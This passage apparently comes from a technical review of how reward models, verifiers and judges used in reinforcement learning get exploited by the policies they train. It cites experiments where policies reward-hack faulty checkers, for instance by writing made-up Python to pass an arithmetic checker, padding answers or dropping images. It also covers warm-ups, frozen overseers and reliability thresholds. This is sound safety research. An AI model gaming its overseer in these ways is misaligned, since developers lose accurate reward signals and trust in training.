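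Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the experiment on arithmetic problems, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", in addition to correct answers. The policy learned to write Python-like code with a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another checker accepted answers within a set relative error of the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, which brought J close to zero, and learning stalled. When the team limited the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the policy ended up worse, apparently because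 it learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A low J at the start can also mislead in the other direction. A checker that rejected every answer in English began with a J near zero, but the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Not every exploit in these experiments spread. When a trigger phrase was rare at the start and appeared mostly in wrong answers, it became rarer still. This is only a little reassuring about the worked example, because the exploit there receives slightly more reward than a right answer, while a wrong answer with the trigger received exactly the same reward as a right one in the experiments.

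### Evidence that a cheap overseer is good enough

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the overseer a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The reward depends on which criteria the overseer judges the answer to meet. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 language models as rubric graders and trained policies against 12 of them. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All three trained on medical questions from HealthBench, and the largest also trained on finance and legal tasks from PRBench. The reference judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

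Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open-weight model, came close to the best overseer almost everywhere. Policies trained against it scored 0.010 lower on average, out of a maximum of 1, and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. Choosing the cheapest overseer with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% and left an average gap of 0.027. On the mixed HealthBench set, that rule left a gap of 0.062 and captured only 46% of the improvement. The team chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so its gap is probably larger on a new task.

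Results for individual overseers fit the J threshold only loosely. The table gives scores on the hard HealthBench questions, along with J values derived from the precision, recall and accuracy that the paper reports for a fixed set of answers.

| Overseer | Accuracy | J | 8B policy's score | 1.7B policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
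| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

LFM2 24B, with a J barely above zero, helped the larger policy a little and ruined the smaller one, whose answers shrank to about one token. Between 0.3 and 0.7, J is a poor predictor of which overseer produces the better policy. Qwen3 8B's J matches that of Gemma 4 26B, yet both policies in the table performed worse after training with Qwen3 8B than before, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why.

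They also did not test for exploitation. With every overseer, the average PRBench answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000 limit. The answers may have become more thorough, or the policies may have learned to write longer answers because length raised their scores.

### Evidence that a weak overseer is not

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the overseer. The reference judge was a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

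Every 25 steps, the team looked at the rubric criteria that the overseer credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Overseer | Prompts | Agreement with the panel at the start | Exploitation rate during training |
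|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria on the starting policy's answers, but 39% of the first new credits were wrong. Average agreement includes many criteria whose credit never changes, so it understates the errors in the part of the reward that is rising. The rise in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence than its level, because even an unchanging policy gains and loses credits by chance between checkpoints, and some of those credits will be wrong. The rise also appeared on medical prompts with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

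The difference showed up on HealthBench too. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving through the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak in the panel's reward without a judge. They collected the policy's answers when it was given the rubric, then compared how probable the policy made those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more of the rubric the policy has absorbed. Within each of the four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. The overseer's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that training should stop earlier.

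Better agreement on the rubric's criteria cannot make up for missing criteria. Even with the stronger overseer, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

### How both results can be true

The length of the runs explains much of the difference, because a weak overseer can lower a policy's score only slightly early in a run and much more later. Plesner and colleagues scored their HealthBench policies at step 99 and their PRBench policies at step 49, whereas the policy overseen by GPT-4o-mini did not peak until step 200. The comparison is rough because steps in the two setups involve different amounts of training, but the losses are similar in size. At its peak, the policy overseen by GPT-4o-mini was 0.023 behind the final score of the policy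 with the stronger overseer, and Plesner and colleagues found average gaps of 0.010 to 0.027.

The two teams also measured different things. A policy can improve overall while exploitation grows. Suppose the overseer accepts 40% of a policy's answers at first and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, so 36% of all answers are both accepted and right. If acceptance rises to 60% and the wrong share of accepted answers to 25%, the share of all answers that are accepted and right rises to 45%. If acceptance then reaches 70% with 40% of accepted answers wrong, that share falls to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, with an overseer that has no false negatives, accuracy falls once the loss from the growing wrong share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. Final scores from a short run may predate that decline.

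Exploitation may also inflate the reward without harming anything else, at least for a while. Gupta and Joshi list a case where leaky unit tests added 8.37 points to the training reward and left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. But they also list coding runs in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Plesner and two colleagues, the main advocates of cheap verifiers, also ran that experiment, so they have themselves found one that was too weak.

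### Accurate overseers that teach slowly

An overseer can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores barely differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound scales as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the overseer's scores on the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound does not depend on the overseer's accuracy, which reflects only the order of its scores.

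Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models, whose scores they put on a common scale. One reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, but they had compressed its scores until the variance was 0.111. It raised the true reward much more slowly than a reward model with an on-policy accuracy of 66% and a variance of 0.630. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial model and does not mean that accuracy hurts. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

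The overseer's accuracy matters more as training continues. With less accurate reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could decline. Policies tended to exploit reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own. These runs used the RLOO training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which should offset some of the effect of compressed scores, but a group whose answers all get the same score provides no training signal under either algorithm. For an overseer that accepts or rejects answers, the variance of the scores is m(1 − m), where m is the fraction accepted, so it approaches zero when the overseer accepts nearly everything. This stalled the arithmetic policies once the false positive rate approached 100%.

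The best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another, because variance depends on the policy's answers. An overseer that passed a gate for an earlier policy needs a new check before a different policy trains on it.

### Setting a threshold for a particular run

The published results do not give a reliability threshold that carries over between runs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training with one overseer that had a J of 0.6 produced one of the best policies, while training with another that had the same J left policies worse than before training. J can still rule out the least reliable overseers. If the confidence interval for J on the starting policy's outputs includes zero, training should wait.

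The labels for this check must come from outside the run. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, with every prompt, answer, reward and gradient, cannot be used to tell whether accepted answers are wrong. If some of the accepted answers in a fully correct run were wrong instead, the overseer would give the same rewards and the record would be identical. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

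A stricter requirement than a positive J follows from the worked example. Developers can compare the acceptance rate for right answers with the rate for each kind of wrong answer separately:

margin = TPR − highest acceptance rate for any kind of wrong answer

In the example, the margin is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, although J is 0.79. In the KL-limited version of the model, a positive margin means that right answers become more likely relative to every kind of wrong answer. Estimating the margin requires deliberate testing, because 1,000 random answers to the hard prompt would contain only about ten exploits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes tests that generate wrong answers and check whether a verifier accepts them before training begins. It cautions that even if these tests find no false positives, the policy may produce some that the generated cases did not include.

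A positive margin over broad categories is not enough either. The fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested had a positive margin over the kinds of junk answer described earlier, but a policy still learned to exploit it. An overseer can reject most answers in a category but nearly always accept one particular string. Testers should therefore measure the margin on the most successful examples they can find in each category, because a category average will overstate it.

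The rest of the threshold depends on how far the policy will train, and developers can set it using a pilot run. They would train the actual policy with the intended prompts and KL penalty, label samples at regular checkpoints, and note when the true reward stops rising. The threshold for the full run should be stricter than the reliability measured at that point. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four runs, a limit of ten points on the rise in the exploitation rate would have separated the two weak overseers, with rises of 26 and 12 points, from the two strong ones, which stayed within 5 points of their starting rates. That limit fits those runs in hindsight, and a new task would need its own. The pilot should also measure how much the overseer's rewards vary within each group, since an overseer that is accurate enough may still give rewards too similar for the policy to learn from.

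A pilot run without exploitation justifies using the overseer only for as much optimization as the pilot covered, because exploitation can start late in training, as it did with Huang and colleagues' verifier.

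## Training the overseer before the policy moves

If an overseer is too unreliable on the starting policy's outputs, developers can train it further in a warm-up before the policy learns from it.

### How a warm-up runs

Developers sample outputs from the starting policy, label them and train the overseer on the labels. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), for example, first fine-tunes the policy on a task and has it generate complete answers. A task verifier grades each answer, and a second model learns to predict the grade from intermediate states of the generation. The two models begin alternating updates only after this training. The paper calls the second model a critic, but it is an overseer because the policy trains directly to raise its predictions.

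The labels can come from people, an answer key or a stronger model. In adversarial training, the overseer is a *discriminator*, which learns to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs written by people or by a stronger model. Each output's label is its origin, so no grading is needed. These labels are easy to collect, but they don't measure how good an output is.

The mix of labels in the overseer's training data also matters. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to judge their own answers to math problems. These answers are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so a model could score well by giving nearly every answer the same verdict. To prevent this, they put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch.

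The simplest warm-up has a fixed length, such as the 20 steps in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). But an overseer can still be close to chance after any number of steps, as Gao and colleagues' reward models were when trained on only 2,000 comparisons. The alternative is a gate that ends the warm-up only when the overseer reaches a set accuracy on outputs held out of its training. If accuracy stops rising before it reaches the target, the overseer probably needs more labels or a larger model.

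### What a warm-up fixes

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) directly tested a discriminator's warm-up. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. The discriminator started as a copy of the policy with an added scoring layer, and learned to score GPT-5-Chat's responses above the policy's. During a one-epoch warm-up, the policy changed by learning to copy GPT-5-Chat's responses, but it received no reward from the discriminator. Two epochs of GRPO followed, with the discriminator still learning.

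The team then removed each model's warm-up in turn. GPT-4o graded the results. On the same scale, GPT-5-Chat scores 51.7 on the main test set.

| Training | Main test set | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying responses only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the policy | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, reinforcement learning did not improve the policy beyond what it had gained from imitation. Only the discriminator's starting point changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of the warm-up. It does not show that the warm-up reduced exploitation, because the team reported only one checkpoint per run, the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with responses of acceptable length. This selection would hide exploitation that appeared after the chosen checkpoint or took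 the form of very long answers.

A second experiment shows that a warm-up alone does not keep the discriminator reliable as the policy changes. Chi and colleagues froze the policy after its epoch of copying, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330. The discriminator had a longer warm-up than in the full method, but the policy outputs in its training data all came from before reinforcement learning, so it became unreliable once the policy changed.

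Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this kind of staleness in an image generator whose image-understanding component supplied the reward. They froze that component and compared its scores on the current policy's images with those of three independent image-preference models. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. In all five runs, the frozen component's scores rose while the independent models' scores fell, which is direct evidence that the policy was exploiting the frozen component.

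*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on a learned reward. When all the human feedback came before policy training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could produce bizarre behavior.

### When a discriminator starts out too strong

With a discriminator, a longer warm-up can also do harm. *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction* (Raheja and Alikaniotis, 2020) varied the discriminator's accuracy at the start of joint training. The policy was a small Transformer that rewrote ungrammatical sentences. Given a sentence and a correction, the discriminator estimated the probability that a person had written the correction. Raheja and Alikaniotis first trained the policy on human corrections until it stopped improving, then used it to generate corrections. They trained the discriminator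 on both the human and the generated corrections until it reached a target accuracy, then trained the two models together.

They repeated this with seven discriminators whose starting accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%. The policy did best on the development set when the discriminator started at 70% to 75%, and poorly when it started at 60%, 65%, 85% or 90%. *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already found the same pattern in Chinese–English translation with five discriminators that started between 60% and 95%. The best starting accuracy there was about 80%, so the best value depends on the task.

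Both papers explain the failures in the same way. A discriminator that is too weak gives the policy poor guidance, so its updates go in more or less random directions. One that is too strong penalizes nearly everything the policy writes. The reward in the translation experiment shows how this can happen:

reward = 0.7(D − 0.5) + 0.3Q

D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the translation, and Q measures, from 0 to 1, how much the translation overlaps with a reference translation. If the discriminator is so strong that D is close to 0 for all the policy's translations, even one with a Q of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.08. The policy then learns to avoid whatever it has just written, with little indication of what to write instead.

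In the grammar experiment the reward was −log(1 − D), which is never negative but becomes almost flat when D is small. If two corrections have log odds of being human of −1 and 1, their rewards are 0.31 and 1.31. If a stronger discriminator moves the log odds to −8 and −6, still 2 apart, the rewards are 0.0003 and 0.0025, and the gap between them is nearly 500 times smaller. GRPO would rescale this gap within each group, but it would magnify any noise in the scores by the same factor.

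A preference model has no obvious upper limit of this kind, because it does a different job. On a balanced sample, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the reference outputs and 1 if the two never overlap. A discriminator's accuracy therefore depends on how far the policy still is from its target, and a perfect discriminator facing a weak policy rejects everything. A preference model can compare two of the policy's own outputs. However accurate it becomes, it still scores the better of two flawed answers higher, and the policy can learn from the difference as long as the scores are spread widely enough.

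Results from language models fit this account. When Chi and colleagues gave their 3-billion-parameter policy a discriminator of 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the policy's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger preference models let the policy gain more.

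So a gate on a discriminator's accuracy needs a maximum as well as a minimum. The two older experiments isolate the effect of starting accuracy, since nothing else differed between runs. But they used small models that predate today's language models, and they measured only how well the policy did the task, without checking for exploitation.

### Language models that learn to verify first

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which no answer key can grade. In each round they trained the verifier, which grades proofs, before the policy, which writes them. They began with 17,503 contest problems and had another DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 0 for fatal errors, 0.5 for minor ones or 1 for a complete proof. The verifier was then trained by reinforcement learning to write an analysis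 of a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

The verifier could exploit that reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while citing errors that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so the increase is a gain in proxy reward, not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

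The policy then started from the verifier's weights and trained on the verifier's scores, and it also had to grade each of its own proofs. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. For a fatally flawed proof, the policy earned nothing if it graded the proof as perfect and up to 0.24 if it correctly graded it 0. Later rounds also trained the verifier before the policy, and in the last two, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores.

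Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120. Those proofs came from a long search that checked each candidate 64 times, so the grades are weak evidence of how often ordinary outputs exploited the verifier. The final verifier graded the single attempts at easier problems. Shao and colleagues did not train a policy against a less prepared verifier for comparison, so their results show that training the verifier first can work but not how much it contributes.

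Chen and colleagues ran a comparison in which one model played both roles, first learning to judge its own answers and then learning to solve problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, after 1,000 steps in total.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
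| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Alternating phases of both | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Judging first helped the two smaller models slightly and made almost no difference to the largest. Judging alone did about as well as judging followed by solving, so the small gains may come from practice at judging rather than from the order. No run tested the order by putting solving first and judging second.

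The experiment also does not test exploitation, because the reward in both phases came from an answer key, never from the model's learned judgments. It suggests, however, that a policy will not reliably become a good overseer just by getting better at its task. On solutions written by another model, the smallest model's judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to only 45.9% after training on solving, but to 62.3% after training on judging.

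### Choosing the first outputs to label

Labels are worth little if the outputs give the labeler nothing to distinguish. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and a person who compares two clips of random movement can hardly say which is better. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the policy move before the overseer had learned anything. For the first 10,000 time steps, a simulated robot earned a reward for novelty:

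r(s) = log(distance from state s to its k-th nearest neighbor among past states)

The robot first earned more reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, so it soon showed a wide range of behavior. Labelers then compared short clips of this behavior, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on that model's rewards. From then on, labeling and policy training alternated.

PEBBLE reuses old experience, which it stores with the reward each step received at the time. Each update to the reward model makes those rewards out of date, so Lee and colleagues rescored all the stored experience after every update. PPO and GRPO learn mostly from fresh outputs, so language-model training needs this step only when it reuses old outputs.

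Lee and colleagues tested both techniques on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per setting. A script made the comparisons using the true reward. Rescoring raised the policy's true reward considerably, and the exploration phase raised it further. The team credits the second gain to more informative labels, but exploration also gave the policy a better start and more experience to reuse, and the test does not separate these effects.

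Exploitation did appear in a different comparison. A simulated walker trained on a hand-written reward reached the maximum score while using only one leg, but it learned to walk on both from 200 human comparisons. This is evidence that human feedback worked better than that particular hand-written reward, but it does not test the exploration phase.

### Testing a reward before training on it

Developers can also delay policy training until the reward passes a test on outputs whose quality they already know. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built such a gate into CARD, a system in which GPT-4 writes a program that computes the reward for a simulated robot task, then revises it after feedback. The reward is a program, not a learned model, but the same test would work on an overseer.

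The first program goes straight to policy training, because there are no recorded attempts to test it on. Each later version must rank the recorded successes above the recorded failures. The strict form of the condition is

lowest average reward per step in any success > highest average reward per step in any failure

CARD accepts a program that gets more than 80% of the ranking right. If a program fails, CARD skips policy training and sends GPT-4 a description of the ranking errors. Each skipped run saves half an hour to about four hours on one graphics card.

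The paper's formula averages reward per step because a robot that succeeds often stops early, while a failed attempt runs to the time limit and can collect more reward in total. But the formula also discounts later rewards before averaging, which can allow a useless program to pass. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the robot does. With the discount of 0.99 per step used for half of the tasks, a 50-step success averages 0.79 and a 500-step failure averages 0.20, so the program passes. Without the discount, both would average 1 and the program would correctly fail.

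CARD matched or beat rewards written by human experts on 10 of 12 tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the ranking feedback on three tasks, success rates fell. The drop shows that the feedback helped GPT-4 write better programs, but it does not isolate the effect of skipping policy training. Success rate measures true reward, but the paper does not track it against the program's score, so the results cannot show whether the gate reduced exploitation.

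The recorded attempts come from policies trained on earlier programs, so the test cannot catch a program that gives a high reward to behavior no earlier policy tried. The test also needs at least one success and one failure, so it cannot help on a task that no policy has solved yet.

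## Keeping the overseer fixed while the policy trains

Once an overseer is reliable enough on the starting policy's outputs, the simplest schedule is to freeze it while the policy trains. In some experiments, a policy trained against a frozen overseer for hundreds of steps without losing true reward, but in others it ended up giving almost no right answers. Few of these experiments changed one feature at a time, so the reasons for the difference are only partly known.

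### What freezing offers

A frozen overseer gives the policy a stable target because it scores the same output the same way at every step, apart from random variation if it is a language model that samples its reasoning. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the reward model kept learning from new human comparisons, so the target kept changing for the robots and game-playing agents being trained. The team chose training algorithms that cope well with a changing reward, and for the robots it also had to adjust how strongly the algorithm encouraged exploration.

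A fixed overseer also makes a run easier to interpret, because the same output always gets the same score. If the average reward on the same prompts rises, the policy's outputs must have changed. When both models are training, the reward may rise only because the overseer has started to score the same outputs higher.

If a frozen overseer reliably rejects a particular junk answer before training, it will still reject that answer at the end. But its error rates can change as the policy's outputs change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unlocking the Critic*, using a frozen model that predicts whether an answer to a math problem will be right. When answers could run to 5,120 tokens, 89.5% of those the model accepted were right. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of answers finished, and 21.3% of the accepted answers were right. A test that took less compute, by cutting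 longer answers off at 1,024 tokens, put the share of accepted answers that were right at 87.9% and would have missed the problem. A policy trained under the short limit raised its share of right answers in training from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy when it had room to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. An audit of frozen weights is therefore valid only for the kind of output the testers used.

Freezing the overseer also makes each training step faster. In Li and colleagues' method, one network supplies both the reward and PPO's value function, and freezing it cut the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds.

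### Keeping the policy from changing its own grader

An overseer that trains alongside the policy may learn from the policy's outputs, which lets the policy influence its own grader. *Prism* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen judge with one that changed along with the policy. The policy was SenseNova-U1, a model that learned to produce tutorials and stories alternating between text and images. The judge started as a copy of SenseNova-U1. It checked the text and images of each output separately, and the two verdicts determined whether the policy would train on the output as a good example, train on a corrected version or learn to avoid the text. The table shows how often the judge passed each part.

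| Stage of training | Frozen judge: text / images | Changing judge: text / images |
|---|---|---|
| Updates 0–7 | 71% / 61% | 71% / 64% |
| Updates 8–15 | 77% / 60% | 90% / 81% |
| Updates 16–23 | 81% / 63% | 94% / 92% |
| Last updates | 84% / 66% | 100% / 46% |

The run with the changing judge stopped after 34 updates, when 70.6% of its outputs contained no image. By then the judge was passing every text. The run with the frozen judge completed all 38 planned updates, and every final output contained an image. Its policy's score on GenEval, an image-generation benchmark that did not use the judge, rose from 85.8 to 89.2.

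The frozen judge agreed with human annotators on 79.8% of 400 verdicts, and 14.4% of the parts it accepted were flawed, so stability in this experiment did not require a highly accurate judge. But the test was mild. It ran for only 38 updates, and the judge's verdicts selected training examples rather than serving as a reward for reinforcement learning. This gave the policy less opportunity to find the judge's errors than PPO or GRPO would have.

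### Why a fixed error costs more over time

The main argument against freezing is that the overseer goes on rewarding the same errors for the whole run. The KL-limited model from the earlier worked example, in which an exploit earns slightly more than a right answer, shows how this adds up. Let p_r and p_e be the shares of right answers and exploits at the start, and let δ be the exploit's advantage in average reward. After an amount of training t,

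exploits / right answers = (p_e / p_r) × e^(δt)

Freezing the overseer keeps δ constant, so exploits overtake right answers at

t = ln(p_r / p_e) / δ

In the example, the policy starts with 5% right answers and 0.95% exploits, and δ is 0.05. Exploits overtake right answers at t = 33. If exploits had started out a thousand times rarer, they would have overtaken right answers at t = 171, which is only about five times as long. Retraining the overseer can make δ negative, after which exploits become rarer relative to right answers.

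If the overseer only accepts or rejects, an exploit can earn at most 1, so δ can be no larger than 0.10 when correct answers pass 90% of the time. If the overseer gives a score with no upper limit, δ has no such bound.

### Early failures in games

The first evidence that freezing the overseer makes exploitation more likely came from simple game-playing agents. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives an example of the bizarre behavior mentioned earlier from the video game Pong. An agent whose reward model had learned only from clips of early play sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. A likely reason is that an agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so early clips show much more clearly that losing is bad than that scoring is good.

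In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, first from human demonstrations and then on a reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 before the agents began training on the reward model and 6,300 during that training. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the game's own score, so the team knew the true reward. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model stopped receiving new comparisons. New agents trained against frozen reward models exploited some of the models but not all.

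A new agent may play differently from the one whose clips trained the reward model, and so reach situations that no comparison covered. That would explain why a reward model can work for one agent and fail for the next. The results show that the problem is old. But these agents were small networks that played from screen images, so we can infer little from them about how fast the problem develops in language models.

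### A frozen critic and an unlimited score

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* reports a much more severe failure. The policy has 105 million parameters and generates a whole answer at once by gradually removing noise from it. The task is Game24, in which the policy must combine four given numbers to make 24, so a program can check every answer. The overseer is the critic introduced earlier, which predicts from a half-finished answer whether the finished one will be right.

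Before policy training began, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual outcomes. When it chose among eight attempts at the same problem, it picked a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice. The team then ran the same training with and without further updates to the critic's final layers. The policy started at 44% accuracy.

| Critic during policy training | Best accuracy on new problems | Final accuracy |
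|---|---|---|
| Final layers retrained after every policy update | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |

The policy improved at first with the frozen critic. At iteration 250, the critic's average score on the training batch was about 3, and 78% of the answers in the batch were right. The score is in log odds, so 3 corresponds to a predicted success rate of 95%. By iteration 1,500, the score had passed 80, which corresponds to a predicted chance of failure below 1 in 10³⁴, but every answer in the batch was wrong. Training the critic on more outputs before freezing it did not help, as the policy still exploited it within a few hundred updates.

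This comparison isolates the effect of freezing, because the two runs otherwise used the same procedure. It does not show that a frozen overseer would fail as badly under PPO or GRPO. Those algorithms learn from the scores of outputs the policy has sampled, so they cannot reinforce an error the policy never makes. Here the half-finished answers consist of continuous numbers, and the training algorithm could calculate which change to the policy's weights would raise the critic's score fastest. This can exploit the critic more effectively, since it can lead the policy toward errors it has never sampled. That is a plausible explanation for the severity of the failure, but the team did not test it by training a policy on sampled scores from the same frozen critic.

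Training pushed up the log odds of success, which have no upper limit, and this may have contributed too. If it had pushed up the predicted probability V instead, each push would have been proportional to V(1 − V), which is 0.045 at log odds of 3 and 0.00005 at log odds of 10. The pressure would have almost vanished once the critic was confident. The team tried this change only with the critic that kept learning, where it lowered final accuracy by 6.1 points, so it is unknown whether it would have protected the frozen critic. The run also had no KL penalty.

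### A frozen critic whose ranking held

Li and colleagues obtained a much better result from a frozen critic. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems for 800 steps of PPO, using an answer key to assign rewards. In that time the critic, which is PPO's value function, learned from about 563,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer would be right. They froze the critic at step 800, went back to the policy from step 700 and continued training that policy with the critic as its only source of reward.

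The critic's raw scores had a flaw. Longer answers scored lower even when they were equally correct, so the policy could raise its reward by writing less. In an early run on the raw score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. The team therefore used 512 graded answers to fit a correction for length, b, and a cutoff:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > 0.52, and 0 otherwise

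Here v is the critic's prediction at the end of the answer. The rule agreed with the answer key on 93.4% of those 512 answers, and the team never refitted it.

Three runs used this yes-or-no reward for 310 to 378 steps without a KL penalty. In the two runs that the team checked, the critic's AUROC on the policy's current outputs showed no significant trend over 310 steps. A policy from one run averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 steps, up from 40.0% at the start. A policy that trained on the answer key averaged 41.8%.

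The cutoff was less stable than the ranking. At the start, the share of answers that earned the reward was 0.5 to 1 percentage point above the share that were right. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. Meanwhile, the share of right answers in training rose by only one or two points, from about 52%, so roughly three quarters of the increase in reward came from a growing number of wrong answers that passed. This exploitation was mild, since accuracy on new problems did not fall. AUROC does not depend on where the cutoff lies, so it could not reveal the problem.

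### When the same critic gave a continuous reward

Li and colleagues also used the corrected score as the reward, without a cutoff. In four runs, they varied how much of the length correction they applied. In the table, correction strength is the spread of the correction among answers to the same prompt, divided by the score gap between right and wrong answers. Accuracy is on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

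| Reward | Strength of correction | Steps | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Continuous | 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Continuous | 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Continuous | 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Yes or no (average of three runs) | 91% | 310–378 | Within 13% | 25.7% | 21.2% |

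All four continuous runs and all three yes-or-no runs ended below their best accuracy. The best of many noisy measurements is nearly always higher than the last one, and the final scores of the yes-or-no runs ranged from 20.0% to 23.8%. Only the declines at strengths of 0% and 56% clearly exceed this noise, and answer length also changed most at those strengths.

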